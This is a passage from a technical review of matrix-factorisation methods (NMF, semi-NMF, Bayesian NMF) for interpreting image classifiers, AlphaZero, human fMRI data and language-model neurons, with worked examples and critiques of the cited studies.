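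Some dimensions remain hard to name. Fel and colleagues attribute this to the network's last layers, which make the activations of all images in a class similar and so merge concepts that earlier layers kept separate. They therefore apply NMF recursively. They take the 10% of crops with the highest loadings on the unclear dimension, record the activations of those crops in an earlier layer, and run NMF again. The new dimensions are sub-concepts of the original one. A person chooses which dimensions to split, so the resulting hierarchy depends partly on what that person finds hard to understand.

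#### Importance

A dimension that people can name may have no influence on the classification. To measure the influence, Fel and colleagues multiply each dimension's loadings by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuild the activations, and pass them through the rest of the network. They repeat this many times and ask how much of the variation in the class score Y each dimension is responsible for. The measure is the total Sobol index,

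Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all multipliers except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y),

where Mᵢ is the multiplier of dimension i. The top of the fraction is the variance that remains, on average, when every other multiplier is held still.

If the score is 3M₁ + M₂, where each multiplier has variance 1/12, the score has variance 10/12 and the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If the score is instead M₁ × M₂, so that a high score requires both dimensions, each index is 4/7. These two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect.

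Earlier work had estimated the importance of dimensions from gradients, which are noisy in deep networks. Fel and colleagues compared the gradient and Sobol rankings by removing dimensions from the reconstruction in order of importance, and by adding them in the same order. With the Sobol ranking, the class score fell faster as dimensions were removed and rose faster as they were added. The same held when they replaced NMF with PCA and two other factorisations, so this result supports the Sobol measure but is little evidence for or against NMF.

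#### Back to the pixels

Averaging over positions loses the heat maps that Collins and colleagues got without extra computation. Fel and colleagues recover them by computing how a small change in each pixel would change a loading. This is difficult because a loading is the solution to an optimisation problem and has no formula to differentiate.

They use the conditions that hold at the solution instead. For every dimension, either the loading is positive and no small change to it would reduce the error, or it is zero and raising it would not help. Written as equations F(w, x) = 0, where w contains the loadings and some auxiliary variables for the constraints and x the activations, the conditions give

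∂w/∂x = −(∂F/∂w)⁻¹ ∂F/∂x.

The wolf from the three-unit network has responses (2, 1, 0) and loadings of 3/2 on "animal" and 0 on "car". Raising the first unit by a small amount δ raises the animal loading by δ/2 and leaves the car loading at zero. Without the non-negativity constraint, ordinary least squares would change the loadings by 5δ/9 and −δ/9, so the wolf's heat map for "car" would show an effect even though the image contains no car. Combining the derivatives of the loadings with the network's own gradients gives the effect of each pixel on each loading, which any standard heat-map method can use to show where a dimension is present.

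In one example, a classifier labels a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. An ordinary heat map shows which region influenced the label. CRAFT's two most influential dimensions for the picture are what Fel and colleagues call "dirt" and "ski pants", both common in photographs of people shovelling snow or soil. This explanation is plausible and the crops support it, but Fel and colleagues chose the name "ski pants" for a group of crops that "padded trousers" or "thick pale fabric" might also fit.

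As a check, the same procedure was applied to a network with random weights, where the dimensions for "chain saw" mostly reflected colour. The recognisable parts found in the trained network therefore depend on what it learned.

### CRAFT's experiments with people

Fel and colleagues tested whether the explanations help people predict a classifier's output. In each of three sessions, participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions and an explanation, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without an explanation. The three tasks were telling huskies from wolves (with a biased classifier), classifying leaves (which is hard for untrained people), and telling kit foxes from red foxes (with a focus on the classifier's mistakes). Between 22 and 32 people saw each of the three concept-based explanations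 in each task. The score is their average accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Saliency (heat map) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heat maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

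On huskies and wolves, people given the full CRAFT explanation predicted the network's output correctly 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for people given no explanation. On leaves, CRAFT beat the best heat-map method by only 0.02. On foxes, people given CRAFT explanations did worse than people given none, and no method beat that baseline. The explanations seem to work best when the network relies on one simple cue. The scores don't test whether a concept's label is right, because a person can learn from a group of crops without agreeing on a name for it.

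A separate study with 73 volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning, tested whether the dimensions are coherent. Each person saw sets of five crops from one class, four from one concept and one from another, and had to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder found, concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruder found, sub-concepts | 74.8% | 67.0% |
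| Sub-concept preferred to its parent | 76.1% | 75.0% |

So the groups are coherent to most viewers. Recursion helped a little, though the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts (p = 0.043, versus 0.18 for the experts). In the task behind the last row, people saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and the broader concept, and chose which it fitted better. They clearly preferred the sub-concept, but a crop tends to look more like the narrower of two groups it belongs to, so many other ways of subdividing a concept would probably have produced a similar preference.

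### FACE and the difference between reconstructing and predicting

CRAFT's importance scores describe how the classifier responds to reconstructed activations. If the reconstruction changes the prediction, the scores explain a decision that the classifier did not make about the original picture. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pictures that the network ResNet-34 had classified correctly. When CRAFT's reconstructions replaced the original activations, accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%.

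Even a small reconstruction error can change the classifier's output substantially, because NMF gives equal weight to every unit while the classifier does not. For example, one unit's activation might never exceed 0.1 in a layer where others reach 2. Leaving that unit out of every pattern adds at most 0.01 to the squared error of a picture. But if the network decides between two classes by computing 20 times this unit's activation minus 1, then for a picture in which the unit is at 0.1, leaving it out lowers the result from 1 to −1 and the probability of the first class from 73% to 27%.

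FACE adds a term for the predictions:

minimise ½‖X − WH‖² + λ KL(p‖q) subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0.

Here p holds the class probabilities for the original activations and q those for the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ), is zero when p and q are identical. By Pinsker's inequality, the absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most √(2 KL). In the example, the divergence is 0.46 and the differences add up to 0.92, just under the bound of 0.96.

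The usual multiplicative updates no longer work, because the new term runs through the classifier. Bhusal and colleagues instead follow the gradient and reset any negative entry to zero after each step. They compared the result with ICE and CRAFT at 25 dimensions. These are the figures for ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes:

| | ICE | CRAFT | FACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.296 | 0.451 | 0.497 |
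| KL divergence | 0.359 | 0.240 | 0.220 |
| Deletion score | 0.484 | 0.752 | 0.891 |
| Insertion score | 0.908 | 0.932 | 0.969 |

ICE has the best reconstruction but the worst predictions, which confirms that a method can reconstruct well and still predict poorly. The deletion score measures how much accuracy the network loses as one removes the dimensions in order of importance, and the insertion score measures how quickly accuracy recovers as one adds them. FACE has the best score on both measures. Its gain over CRAFT is larger with a second network, MobileNetV2, where the divergence falls from 0.400 to 0.221 and the deletion score rises from 0.646 to 0.882.

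It is less clear that the added term causes the gain. In a sweep over λ, also with ResNet-34 and 10,000 ImageNet pictures, the divergence was 0.302 both at λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the term has almost no weight, and at 10⁻⁵, the value Bhusal and colleagues use for ImageNet in their tests of rank. It rose to 0.420 at 0.1 and to 1.744 at 100,000. At a true minimum, a larger λ can never give a larger divergence, because swapping the two solutions would then improve at least one of them. The rise therefore means that the algorithm stopped short of the minimum. Even the lowest divergence in the sweep is higher than the 0.240 reported for CRAFT in the main comparison. However, replacing the divergence with a squared error on the class scores worsened the result from 0.220 to 0.315, so the choice of term seems to matter somewhat.

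FACE's most important dimension can also seem to represent a different concept from CRAFT's. For a rabbit, CRAFT's looks like "head" and FACE's like "fur". For the class "gray hair" in a collection of celebrity portraits, CRAFT's top dimension covers hair, while FACE's covers facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on something less intuitive than hair. They did not test whether people can understand FACE's dimensions.

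### What an SVD-based start does for stability

Bhusal and colleagues choose the starting values with a procedure called NNDSVD instead of using random numbers. NNDSVD begins with the singular value decomposition (SVD) of the table, which writes the table as a sum of layers, ordered by how much they explain. Each layer is a pattern multiplied by a column of loadings, and most layers contain both positive and negative entries. NNDSVD separates the positive entries of a layer's pattern and loadings from the negative ones, keeps whichever set is larger, drops any minus signs, and uses the result as the starting value for one dimension.

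For the ImageNet class "golf", they compared this start with a random one:

| | Random start | SVD-based start |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| KL divergence | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| Deletion score | 0.39 | 0.92 |
| Similarity of patterns across data subsets | 0.64 | 0.84 |

For this class, the initialisation made a bigger difference than the choice between CRAFT and FACE did in the main comparison. The higher error of the random fits suggests that they reached worse solutions or stopped too early, which would also make their patterns less alike. The last row again covers different subsets of the pictures, not different seeds, and only one class.

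A fixed start makes a run repeatable, but the answer can still be one of many. Take the park and the street, with responses (2, 1) and (1, 2). The first layer of their SVD spreads evenly over both photographs and both units. In the second layer, the positive and negative sets are equally large, so a tie-breaking rule has to choose between them. If it keeps the positive set, the second dimension starts with zeros for the building unit and for the street. Lee and Seung's multiplicative updates never change a zero, so the fit ends with the patterns (1, 2) and (1, 0), or "street" and "trees". If the rule keeps the negative set, the fit ends with "park" and "buildings". Both pairs reproduce the responses exactly, as do "trees" with "buildings" and "park" with "street". Repeated runs would return the same pair each time because of a convention in the software.

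This matters for CRAFT too, because the standard software that Fel and colleagues used also starts from an SVD, though a partly random one. They acknowledge that their solutions may not be unique but find the low variance between runs reassuring. In their repeated runs, with five seeds and 100,000 pictures each, they measured the curves for removing and adding dimensions. They did not match dimensions between runs, and different dimensions can produce similar curves.

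Bhusal and colleagues also averaged scores over five runs with different seeds. The scores vary little for FACE but sometimes vary a lot for CRAFT. On the celebrity portraits with ResNet-34, for example, CRAFT's mean KL divergence was 0.110, with a standard deviation of 0.066. Because the runs again measured only scores, they don't show how often a dimension such as "ski pants" would reappear from an independent random start with either method.

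### AlphaZero's 720 factors

An image classifier learns from human labels, so it is not surprising that some of its dimensions match human words. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess at a superhuman level, learned only by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) mostly looked for human concepts in its network by training probes, simple models that predict a given chess quantity from the activations. Because a probe can find only what someone thought to look for, they also used NMF to see what would emerge without a list of concepts.

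AlphaZero's network has 20 blocks, and each outputs 256 non-negative numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board. The arrangement matches that of Collins and colleagues, with board squares in place of grid positions. McGrath and colleagues took 10,000 chess positions and made each square a row, which gave a table of 640,000 rows and 256 columns for each block. They used 36 dimensions, which they call factors, per block, or 720 in total.

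Each AlphaZero factor was interpreted by overlaying its 64 loadings for a position on the chessboard, one per square. This assumes that the activations at a square describe what happens around that square. The network's design encourages this but doesn't enforce it.

McGrath and colleagues present four kinds of factor that they could read:

- One follows the diagonal moves available to the side whose turn it is. In the first block it marks only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. Each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so longer moves take several blocks to compute.
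- Another does the same for the opponent's diagonal moves.
- A factor in the third block appears to count how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square, which would help in calculating exchanges.
- A further factor appears to mark good moves for the current player, with a high loading on a square where an undefended queen can be captured.

Naming these factors took more knowledge than naming a factor "dog" or "wheel". The heat map for the third factor is a pattern of lighter and darker squares. To interpret it, a viewer has to know how each piece moves, work out which pieces reach a given square, and notice that their number matches the square's shade. The fourth name also requires judging which moves are good. A viewer who did not play chess probably could not label the same 64 numbers.

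Most factors in the later blocks had no explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the link between activations and squares may break down, or that the factors may represent something too complex to understand without tracing it from earlier blocks. NMF found the factors without a list of concepts, but a factor was named only if it resembled something chess players already know. The unnamed factors could be new chess ideas or products of the factorisation, and the heat maps alone are not enough to tell which.

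The factor names they did give fit most of the randomly chosen positions they looked at. They say an interpretation is definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. For the third factor, that could mean adding an attacker and checking whether the loading on the attacked square rises.

"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" reports no repeated NMF fits, so we don't know how many of its 720 factors would reappear with another random seed. Probes of a second AlphaZero training run showed that human concepts developed in much the same way as in the first. This doesn't test whether the factors are stable across NMF fits, because retraining changes the network. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of four trained networks strongly preferred one reply for Black and the other two a different one. A factor could therefore appear in every NMF fit to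 one network and still be missing from another network.

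## NMF on recordings from human visual cortex

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. The scanner records a signal from each of many small cubes of brain, called voxels, and some processing turns this signal into one number per voxel for each image a person looks at. These numbers form the same kind of table as a network layer's activations, with images as rows and voxels as columns.

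A voxel is much coarser than a unit of a network, because it contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to the US National Science Foundation. Suppose neurons that prefer faces supply 70% of a voxel's response and neurons that prefer food supply 30%. The voxel then responds more to a portrait than to a pizza, and comparing categories voxel by voxel would not reveal the food neurons. Other voxels mix the two populations in different proportions, so a factorisation may be able to separate them.

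In X ≈ WH, each column of W is now a response profile, showing how strongly one dimension responds to each image. The matching row of H is a map over the cortex, showing how much that dimension contributes to each voxel's response. The algorithm has no information about what the images show or where the voxels are.

In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) first tried an approach based on PCA and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent dimensions and allows negative numbers. Some of the resulting dimensions mixed positive and negative responses, and flipping their signs could not make all the responses positive. They switched to NMF because responses in this part of the brain usually rise when a picture appears, and a population of neurons cannot make up a negative share of a voxel.

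Standardised fMRI responses include negative numbers, so the table still needs preparation. Khosla and colleagues subtracted each voxel's lowest response from all its responses. If the lowest was −3 and the average was 0, the average becomes 3, and nearly every image now seems to activate the voxel. As with the torso in the stick-figure drawings, this constant can be divided among the dimensions in many ways, and very few zeros remain to narrow down the solution.

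### What Bayesian NMF adds

Plain NMF returns one pair of matrices. Bayesian NMF starts from a statistical model and asks which pairs are plausible given the data. In the model, each entry of X is the matching entry of WH plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The entries of W and H have exponential prior distributions with rates ρ and γ, which rule out negative values and make small values more likely than large ones. For a given σ², the most probable pair minimises

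½‖X − WH‖² + σ²ρ Σ W + σ²γ Σ H subject to W ≥ 0 and H ≥ 0.

The priors therefore amount to Hoyer's sparsity penalty applied to both factors, with λ = σ²ρ for the loadings. The model estimates σ² from the data, so noisier recordings get a heavier penalty.

Researchers average over plausible pairs of factor matrices instead of computing the most probable pair. They use Gibbs sampling, which redraws each unknown in turn from its distribution given the data and the current values of the other unknowns. Van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs (2026), in *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, ran 3,000 rounds, discarded the first 1,000 and averaged every fifth round of the rest. Averaging removes exact zeros. For example, if the best unconstrained value of a loading is one standard deviation below 0, plain NMF sets the loading to 0, while the average of the permitted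 values is about half a standard deviation above 0.

The probabilities also help choose the rank. Khosla and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalises every extra parameter, and chose about 20 dimensions per person. Both studies repeated the fit from many random starts.

### A dimension for food

Both studies used the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which eight people each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes over 30 to 40 scanning sessions. Most photographs were shown to only one person, but all eight people saw 515 of them three times. Khosla and colleagues analysed the ventral visual pathway, a stretch of cortex on the underside of the brain that helps recognise objects, people and places.

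The researchers ran Bayesian NMF 50 times on each person's data, which gave 1,000 response profiles per person. They then applied the consensus method from gene-expression research, grouping the profiles that passed its filter into 20 clusters and taking the median of each cluster. A dimension can be kept without appearing in all 50 runs.

Next they looked for dimensions that several people share. They took one dimension from each of four people, correlated the response profiles on the photographs that all four had seen, and averaged the six pairwise correlations. They kept the combination with the highest average out of 160,000, removed its four dimensions and repeated the search. Five sets reached an average correlation of at least 0.5. Selecting the best matches inflates these averages, but chance can hardly explain them, because with 515 images the correlation between two unrelated profiles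 typically differs from zero by only about 0.04.

Agreement across people is a harder test than agreement across seeds, because each fit uses a different brain and mostly different photographs. However, both tests keep the method, the preprocessing and the type of photograph the same. Requiring agreement across people also discards any dimension particular to one person, which here could include any of the other 15 or so.

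Khosla and colleagues developed the analysis on four participants, publicly registered their hypotheses and methods, and then repeated the analysis on the other four. They found the same five dimensions in both groups. The first group's dimensions explained about half of the replicable variance in the second group's reliable voxels, which made up 46% of the pathway.

To label the dimensions, the researchers inspected the photographs with the highest responses. Four dimensions matched scenes, faces, text and bodies, categories for which earlier work had already found selective regions. The remaining dimension, which nobody had specified in advance, responded most to pictures of food, such as pizza slices, broccoli and bananas.

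Online workers then rated how prominent each category was in each photograph. The workers were unsure what the question meant for scenes, so two experts on scene-selective cortex instead predicted how strongly each image would activate it. The scene ratings therefore depend on the experts' knowledge of the region as much as on the meaning of "scene".

The top food pictures also tended to have warm colours, curved outlines and rich texture, any of which could have caused the response. The dimension's response still correlated at 0.58 with food ratings after controlling for these features, but at only 0.16 with a measure of warm, object-like colour after controlling for food. In every participant, cool-coloured food also produced stronger responses than warm-coloured pictures of other things.

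Mixing within voxels may explain why earlier studies missed the effect. The food dimension correlated with the food ratings at 0.53 on average, compared with 0.41 for the 1% of voxels that contribute most to that dimension. Separating the populations made no significant difference for faces.

Khosla and colleagues also trained a model to predict the food dimension's response and ran it on 1.2 million pictures. The 1,000 pictures with the highest predicted response all contained food, even in greyscale. This supports the label "food" only to the extent that the model correctly predicts brain responses to kinds of pictures it was not trained on, and testing that would require new scans.

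### Testing the label "food"

If the label is right, food should produce a stronger response than other things in new people and new kinds of picture. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the idea without NMF in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*. They labelled 1,000 photographs from the same dataset by hand and looked for voxels that responded more to food than to the other labelled categories. They found two strips of these voxels, on either side of the fusiform face area, a region known for its response to faces.

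They then scanned four new people, who saw greyscale pictures of food on scrambled backgrounds, along with faces, bodies, houses and words. All four had food-selective regions next to the face area, so the effect requires neither colour nor a natural scene. But the comparison included no ordinary objects, so a region that responded more strongly to any hand-sized object would also have appeared food-selective.

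Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher (2024), in *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex*, tested the NMF dimension in six new people. They used 50 of the original photographs to estimate its map in each brain, then measured its response to other pictures. The response was higher to food than to other things in further photographs from the dataset, and removing the colour made little difference, as the model had predicted. The difference between food and other things was smaller in tabletop views. When objects were cut out and placed on a white background, the response to food was no higher than to other things.

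Thus, a prediction based on the label failed when two of the researchers who had proposed the label tested it. Fang and colleagues conclude that the dimension does not respond selectively to all food images and that its response may depend on the surroundings. Jain's positive result with cut-out food does not contradict this, because the comparison pictures were different. A narrower label such as "food in an everyday setting" fits both results, but it also needs testing on pictures chosen for that purpose.

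Another possible label for the food dimension is graspability. In *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (Ritchie, Andrews and colleagues, 2024), 20 people saw tools, animals, other objects and foods usually eaten by hand. Compared with animals, food and tools activated similar areas. On the side of the brain, the overlap was about 43% of the area that responded to either, and other manipulable objects did not activate that region. For that region, this favours the label "graspable and used in a typical way" over "food". On the underside, where Khosla and colleagues found their dimension, other objects also produced a strong response, so the evidence for graspability is weaker.

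Visual cortex may have two food regions that respond to food for different reasons. In *Object dimensions underlying food selectivity in visual cortex*, Cortinovis, Orlandi and colleagues (2025) found one region between the face and scene regions, where clutter and, to a lesser extent, colour affected the response. They found another further to the side, which partly overlapped with regions for tools. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex*, from September 2026, still describes the basis of food selectivity as debated.

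### What the face area responds to

Neuroscientists usually name a region after the category it prefers in a short separate scan called a localiser. The fusiform face area (FFA) responds more to faces than to bodies, places, written characters and objects. Similarly, the extrastriate body area (EBA) prefers bodies and the parahippocampal place area (PPA) prefers places. Van Dyck and colleagues ran Bayesian NMF on each area separately to find out what else it encodes.

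They used the four people who had completed every session of the Natural Scenes Dataset. To choose the rank, they divided each table into four blocks and fitted the model to one block. They then used that fit and two of the other blocks to predict the last block, which shared neither images nor voxels with the first. They kept the rank with the lowest prediction error, ran 100 fits from different seeds, and combined them into a consensus. They matched dimensions across the four people much as Khosla and colleagues had, but accepted matches with an average correlation above 0.3.

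| Area | Dimensions shared by all four people | Dimensions with a clear label | Mean correlation between people | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 8 | 8 | 0.46 | 33% |
| EBA | 20 | 19 | 0.49 | 39% |
| PPA | 10 | 9 | 0.45 | 29% |

The counts depend on the threshold. The mean correlation is below 0.5 in all three areas, so some of these dimensions would have failed the earlier study's rule.

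To label each dimension, 38 people looked at its 20 highest-scoring images and wrote down what the images had in common. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, then scored every proposed label against all the training images, giving more weight to images with a stronger response, which is better than relying on the top 20 alone. However, the instructions asked for concrete words about visible elements, and the researchers removed labels they considered too generic, such as "colorful images". A dimension driven by colour would therefore have been unlikely to get an accurate label. Van Dyck and colleagues describe the labels as hypotheses.

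In each area, the most consistent dimensions were for its preferred category. The FFA also had dimensions for bodies, groups of people, sports, animals, food and text. Dimensions in the EBA distinguished hands, arms and whole bodies, while those in the PPA distinguished indoor from outdoor scenes and open from enclosed ones. The EBA and PPA also had dimensions for food.

The FFA's extra dimensions could still be points on one scale from "very face-like" to "not face-like at all". Their raw response profiles were similar, with mean cosines above 0.64, but the shift that makes the data non-negative would produce high cosines anyway. After the researchers subtracted a mean profile, the cosines in the FFA fell to about −0.13. If, as their wording suggests, this was the average over the area's dimensions, the fall is weak evidence against a single scale, because subtracting the average of eight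 equally variable profiles brings their mean cosine to about −1/7. Better evidence is that the face-related dimensions resembled one another no more than they resembled the rest, since they would have been much more alike if they lay on a single scale.

Weakly selective voxels at the edge of the area don't seem to explain the variety either. More face-selective voxels were not clearly tuned to fewer dimensions (r = 0.23, p = 0.06), although four people are too few to rule out a modest relationship. The most face-selective voxels also responded to the dimensions for bodies and animals.

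The name "face area" therefore describes what the region prefers, but not everything it responds to. The region's dimensions also helped to predict responses in body-selective areas, and a face dimension found in the EBA reappeared in several face areas. These results do not show that individual neurons respond to both faces and food, because separate groups of neurons in one voxel would produce the same responses.

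### What the recordings limit

Samples of eight and four people are small for claims about the human brain. The four people in the 2026 study are also the four on whom Khosla and colleagues developed their analysis, so the two studies' agreement on food dimensions comes partly from analysing the same recordings twice. The scans by Jain, Fang and others are more valuable as replications, although they also involved small groups.

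Both studies averaged three viewings of each image to reduce noise, and van Dyck and colleagues excluded voxels with a weak signal. A real dimension may still fail to match across people because the recordings are noisy or because the dimension differs between individuals. Van Dyck and colleagues note that the non-negativity constraint may also make the method miss information carried by inhibition.

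The experimenters also chose the images, taking them from COCO, a collection of photographs built for training computer vision. Foods make up 13 of its 80 object categories. Khosla and colleagues tested whether this alone could create a food dimension by refitting the model to equal numbers of pictures from nine categories. The refitted model again had one dimension selective for faces and another for food, but none for airplanes, clocks, giraffes or the other four categories. Including many pictures of a category is therefore not enough to produce a dimension for it.

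The check cannot reveal dimensions for features that are missing from the photographs or vary too little across them. More controlled experiments have found responses to separate parts of the face, but no dimensions for face parts appeared in the FFA. Van Dyck and colleagues suggest that the faces in these photographs may have been too small and too similar.

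## Semi-NMF on the neurons of language models

The negative numbers in the brain recordings came from standardising the data, so Khosla and colleagues could remove them by adding a constant to each voxel. In a language model, negative activations are part of the computation.

Each layer of such a model contains an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes one token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, at a time. Researchers call its hidden units neurons. If h is the token's representation on entering the MLP, the activations are a = σ(W_K h), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, and the output is

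MLP(h) = W_V a = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where vⱼ is a fixed vector that belongs to neuron j. The model adds this output to the residual stream, the running total that carries a token's representation from layer to layer. A neuron with a positive activation adds its vector, and one with a negative activation subtracts it.

A neuron's main contribution can come from its negative activations. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations promote the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Rectifying the activations before NMF would delete these negative values. Adding a constant, as in the fMRI studies, would keep the information but make every inactive neuron look active.

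Semi-NMF avoids both problems, since only the loadings have to be non-negative. Parekh, Khayatan and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models*, chose it for this reason to study a model that captions images. They collected the residual stream from just before the model wrote a given word, such as "dog", over many images, and fitted 20 dimensions with a sparsity penalty on the loadings. They named each dimension from the five images with the highest loadings on it and the words that its pattern makes most likely. The "dog" dimensions included ones for hot dogs, black dogs, long-haired dogs, puppies, and dogs together with cats.

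Parekh and colleagues also compared semi-NMF with k-means and PCA. On average, two "dog" dimensions from k-means shared half their words, compared with 9% for semi-NMF and almost none for PCA, but PCA's words matched new images poorly. For "bus", simply using the longest representation vectors as patterns gave words that matched new images better than semi-NMF's did (0.667 versus 0.634 on an automatic score).

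### Factorising the neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-NMF to the neurons themselves. They put the activations in a matrix A with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as

A ≈ ZY subject to Y ≥ 0.

This transposes the earlier scheme, so the columns of Z are the patterns and the rows of Y hold the loadings. Each pattern describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together, with a positive or negative weight for each neuron.

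The fit starts from random numbers and alternates between the two updates of Ding and colleagues, with a small constant added to keep the least-squares step for the patterns stable. In the other step, which leaves the patterns fixed, the loadings change by

Y ← Y ∘ √(([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) ⊘ ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y)),

where [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries of a matrix and [ ]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones.

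Suppose there is one pattern, (1, −1), and a token with activations (2, −2). The pattern's dot product with the activations is 4, and its dot product with itself is 2. A loading of 1 therefore grows by a factor of √(4/2) to 1.41, then to 1.68, and approaches the correct value of 2. For a token with the opposite activations, (−2, 2), the numerator is zero, so the new loading is zero too. Two opposite patterns of activity therefore need two dimensions, whereas PCA would represent both with one dimension, using loadings of opposite sign.

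During training, Shafran and colleagues also keep only the 1% of entries in each pattern with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this leaves about 143 nonzero entries. In GPT-2 Small they keep 5%, or about 154 of 3,072.

This limit shortens the list of neurons and also excludes many of the equally good solutions of plain semi-NMF. For example, a mixture of two patterns with mostly different neurons would need nearly twice as many entries as the limit allows. However, patterns that share most of their neurons are still easy to mix.

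Multiplying a pattern z by the MLP's output weights gives f = W_V z, the vector that this group of neurons adds to the residual stream. Multiplying f by the matrix that converts the model's final representation into token scores then shows which tokens the group promotes directly. Sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream also find such directions, but they don't identify the neurons that produce them.

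### Concept detection

To test whether the dimensions respond to nameable concepts, Shafran and colleagues fitted them to a dataset of only 200 sentences. They picked 20 concepts at random from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues sparse autoencoder features, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. They ran the sentences through Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small and fitted 100 to 400 dimensions in several layers of each model.

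GPT-4o-mini then described each dimension from its highest-loading tokens. In Llama, one dimension was labelled as the word "resonate", another as implementing or establishing something, and another as historical documentation. For each description, a language model wrote five sentences that express the concept and five on an unrelated topic. The score is

log(mean similarity on concept sentences / mean similarity on neutral sentences),

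where the similarity for a sentence is the highest cosine between the dimension's pattern and the activations of any of its tokens.

With 100 dimensions, more than 75% had a positive score, meaning they matched the concept sentences better than the neutral ones. A description unrelated to its dimension should still give a positive score about half the time, so the size of the score matters too. In Llama the average score was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. If the logarithm is natural, these correspond to typical ratios of about 20, 2.2 and 1.6. Raising the rank usually improved the scores but lowered them in layer 12 of Gemma.

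The semi-NMF dimensions did about as well as, and sometimes better than, features from Llamascope and Gemmascope, two public collections of large sparse autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. The public features came with descriptions from Neuronpedia, so part of any difference may be due to how the labels were written. Semi-NMF also beat sparse autoencoders with 100 features trained on the same sentences. Shafran and colleagues trained 252 of these autoencoders and still had difficulty. With a weak sparsity penalty, the features were active almost everywhere, and with a strong one, many were never active. The comparison shows that semi-NMF works with little data, a setting for which sparse autoencoders were not designed.

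### Steering the model's text

To measure each dimension's influence on the output, Shafran and colleagues added or subtracted its vector while the model continued the words "I think that". They used seven strengths, each set to change the model's predictions by a given KL divergence, and generated eight continuations for each combination of strength and sign, or 112 per dimension. GPT-4o-mini rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept and again for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is zero if either is zero. Each dimension's final score is the one from its best combination of strength and sign.

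Semi-NMF beat both kinds of sparse autoencoder in every layer tested. It also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average representation of 72 neutral sentences from that of 72 sentences about a known concept. This comparison is more impressive because, according to Barez and colleagues, supervised methods often outperform sparse autoencoders at detection and steering.

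Steering was still weak in absolute terms. In Llama, semi-NMF's average combined score ranged from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. Changes in the first layer affect every later layer and often made the text incoherent.

Choosing the best strength and sign also makes a good score less informative about what a direction means. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026), one steering vector produces four different behaviours at four strengths. Hewitt trained the vector to do this, and the effect of a semi-NMF dimension may vary less with strength. But success at one strength does not show what the same group of neurons does at others, including those at which it is normally active.

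### Merging dimensions, and the days of the week

Whereas CRAFT split unclear dimensions into narrower ones, Shafran and colleagues looked for broader ones. They factorised the pattern matrix Z again with fewer dimensions, so that each narrow pattern became a sum of broader ones, and repeated this at ranks 400, 200, 100 and 50. They then adjusted all the levels together to fit the original activations.

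On 200 sentences about units of time, GPT-2 Small's dimensions for particular days merged into broader ones such as "weekend" and finally into "day of week". Large sparse autoencoders show the reverse, called feature splitting, in which one feature of a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one.

Shafran and colleagues marked the strongest neurons in each day's pattern and counted the overlaps between days. All seven days shared a core set of neurons. Saturday and Sunday shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays, and each day also had neurons that no other day shared.

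They then amplified these groups in GPT-2 Large, again after "I think that", and measured how much each day's logit changed, the logit being the score from which the model computes a token's probability. When one token's logit rises by 1 relative to another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by about 2.7.

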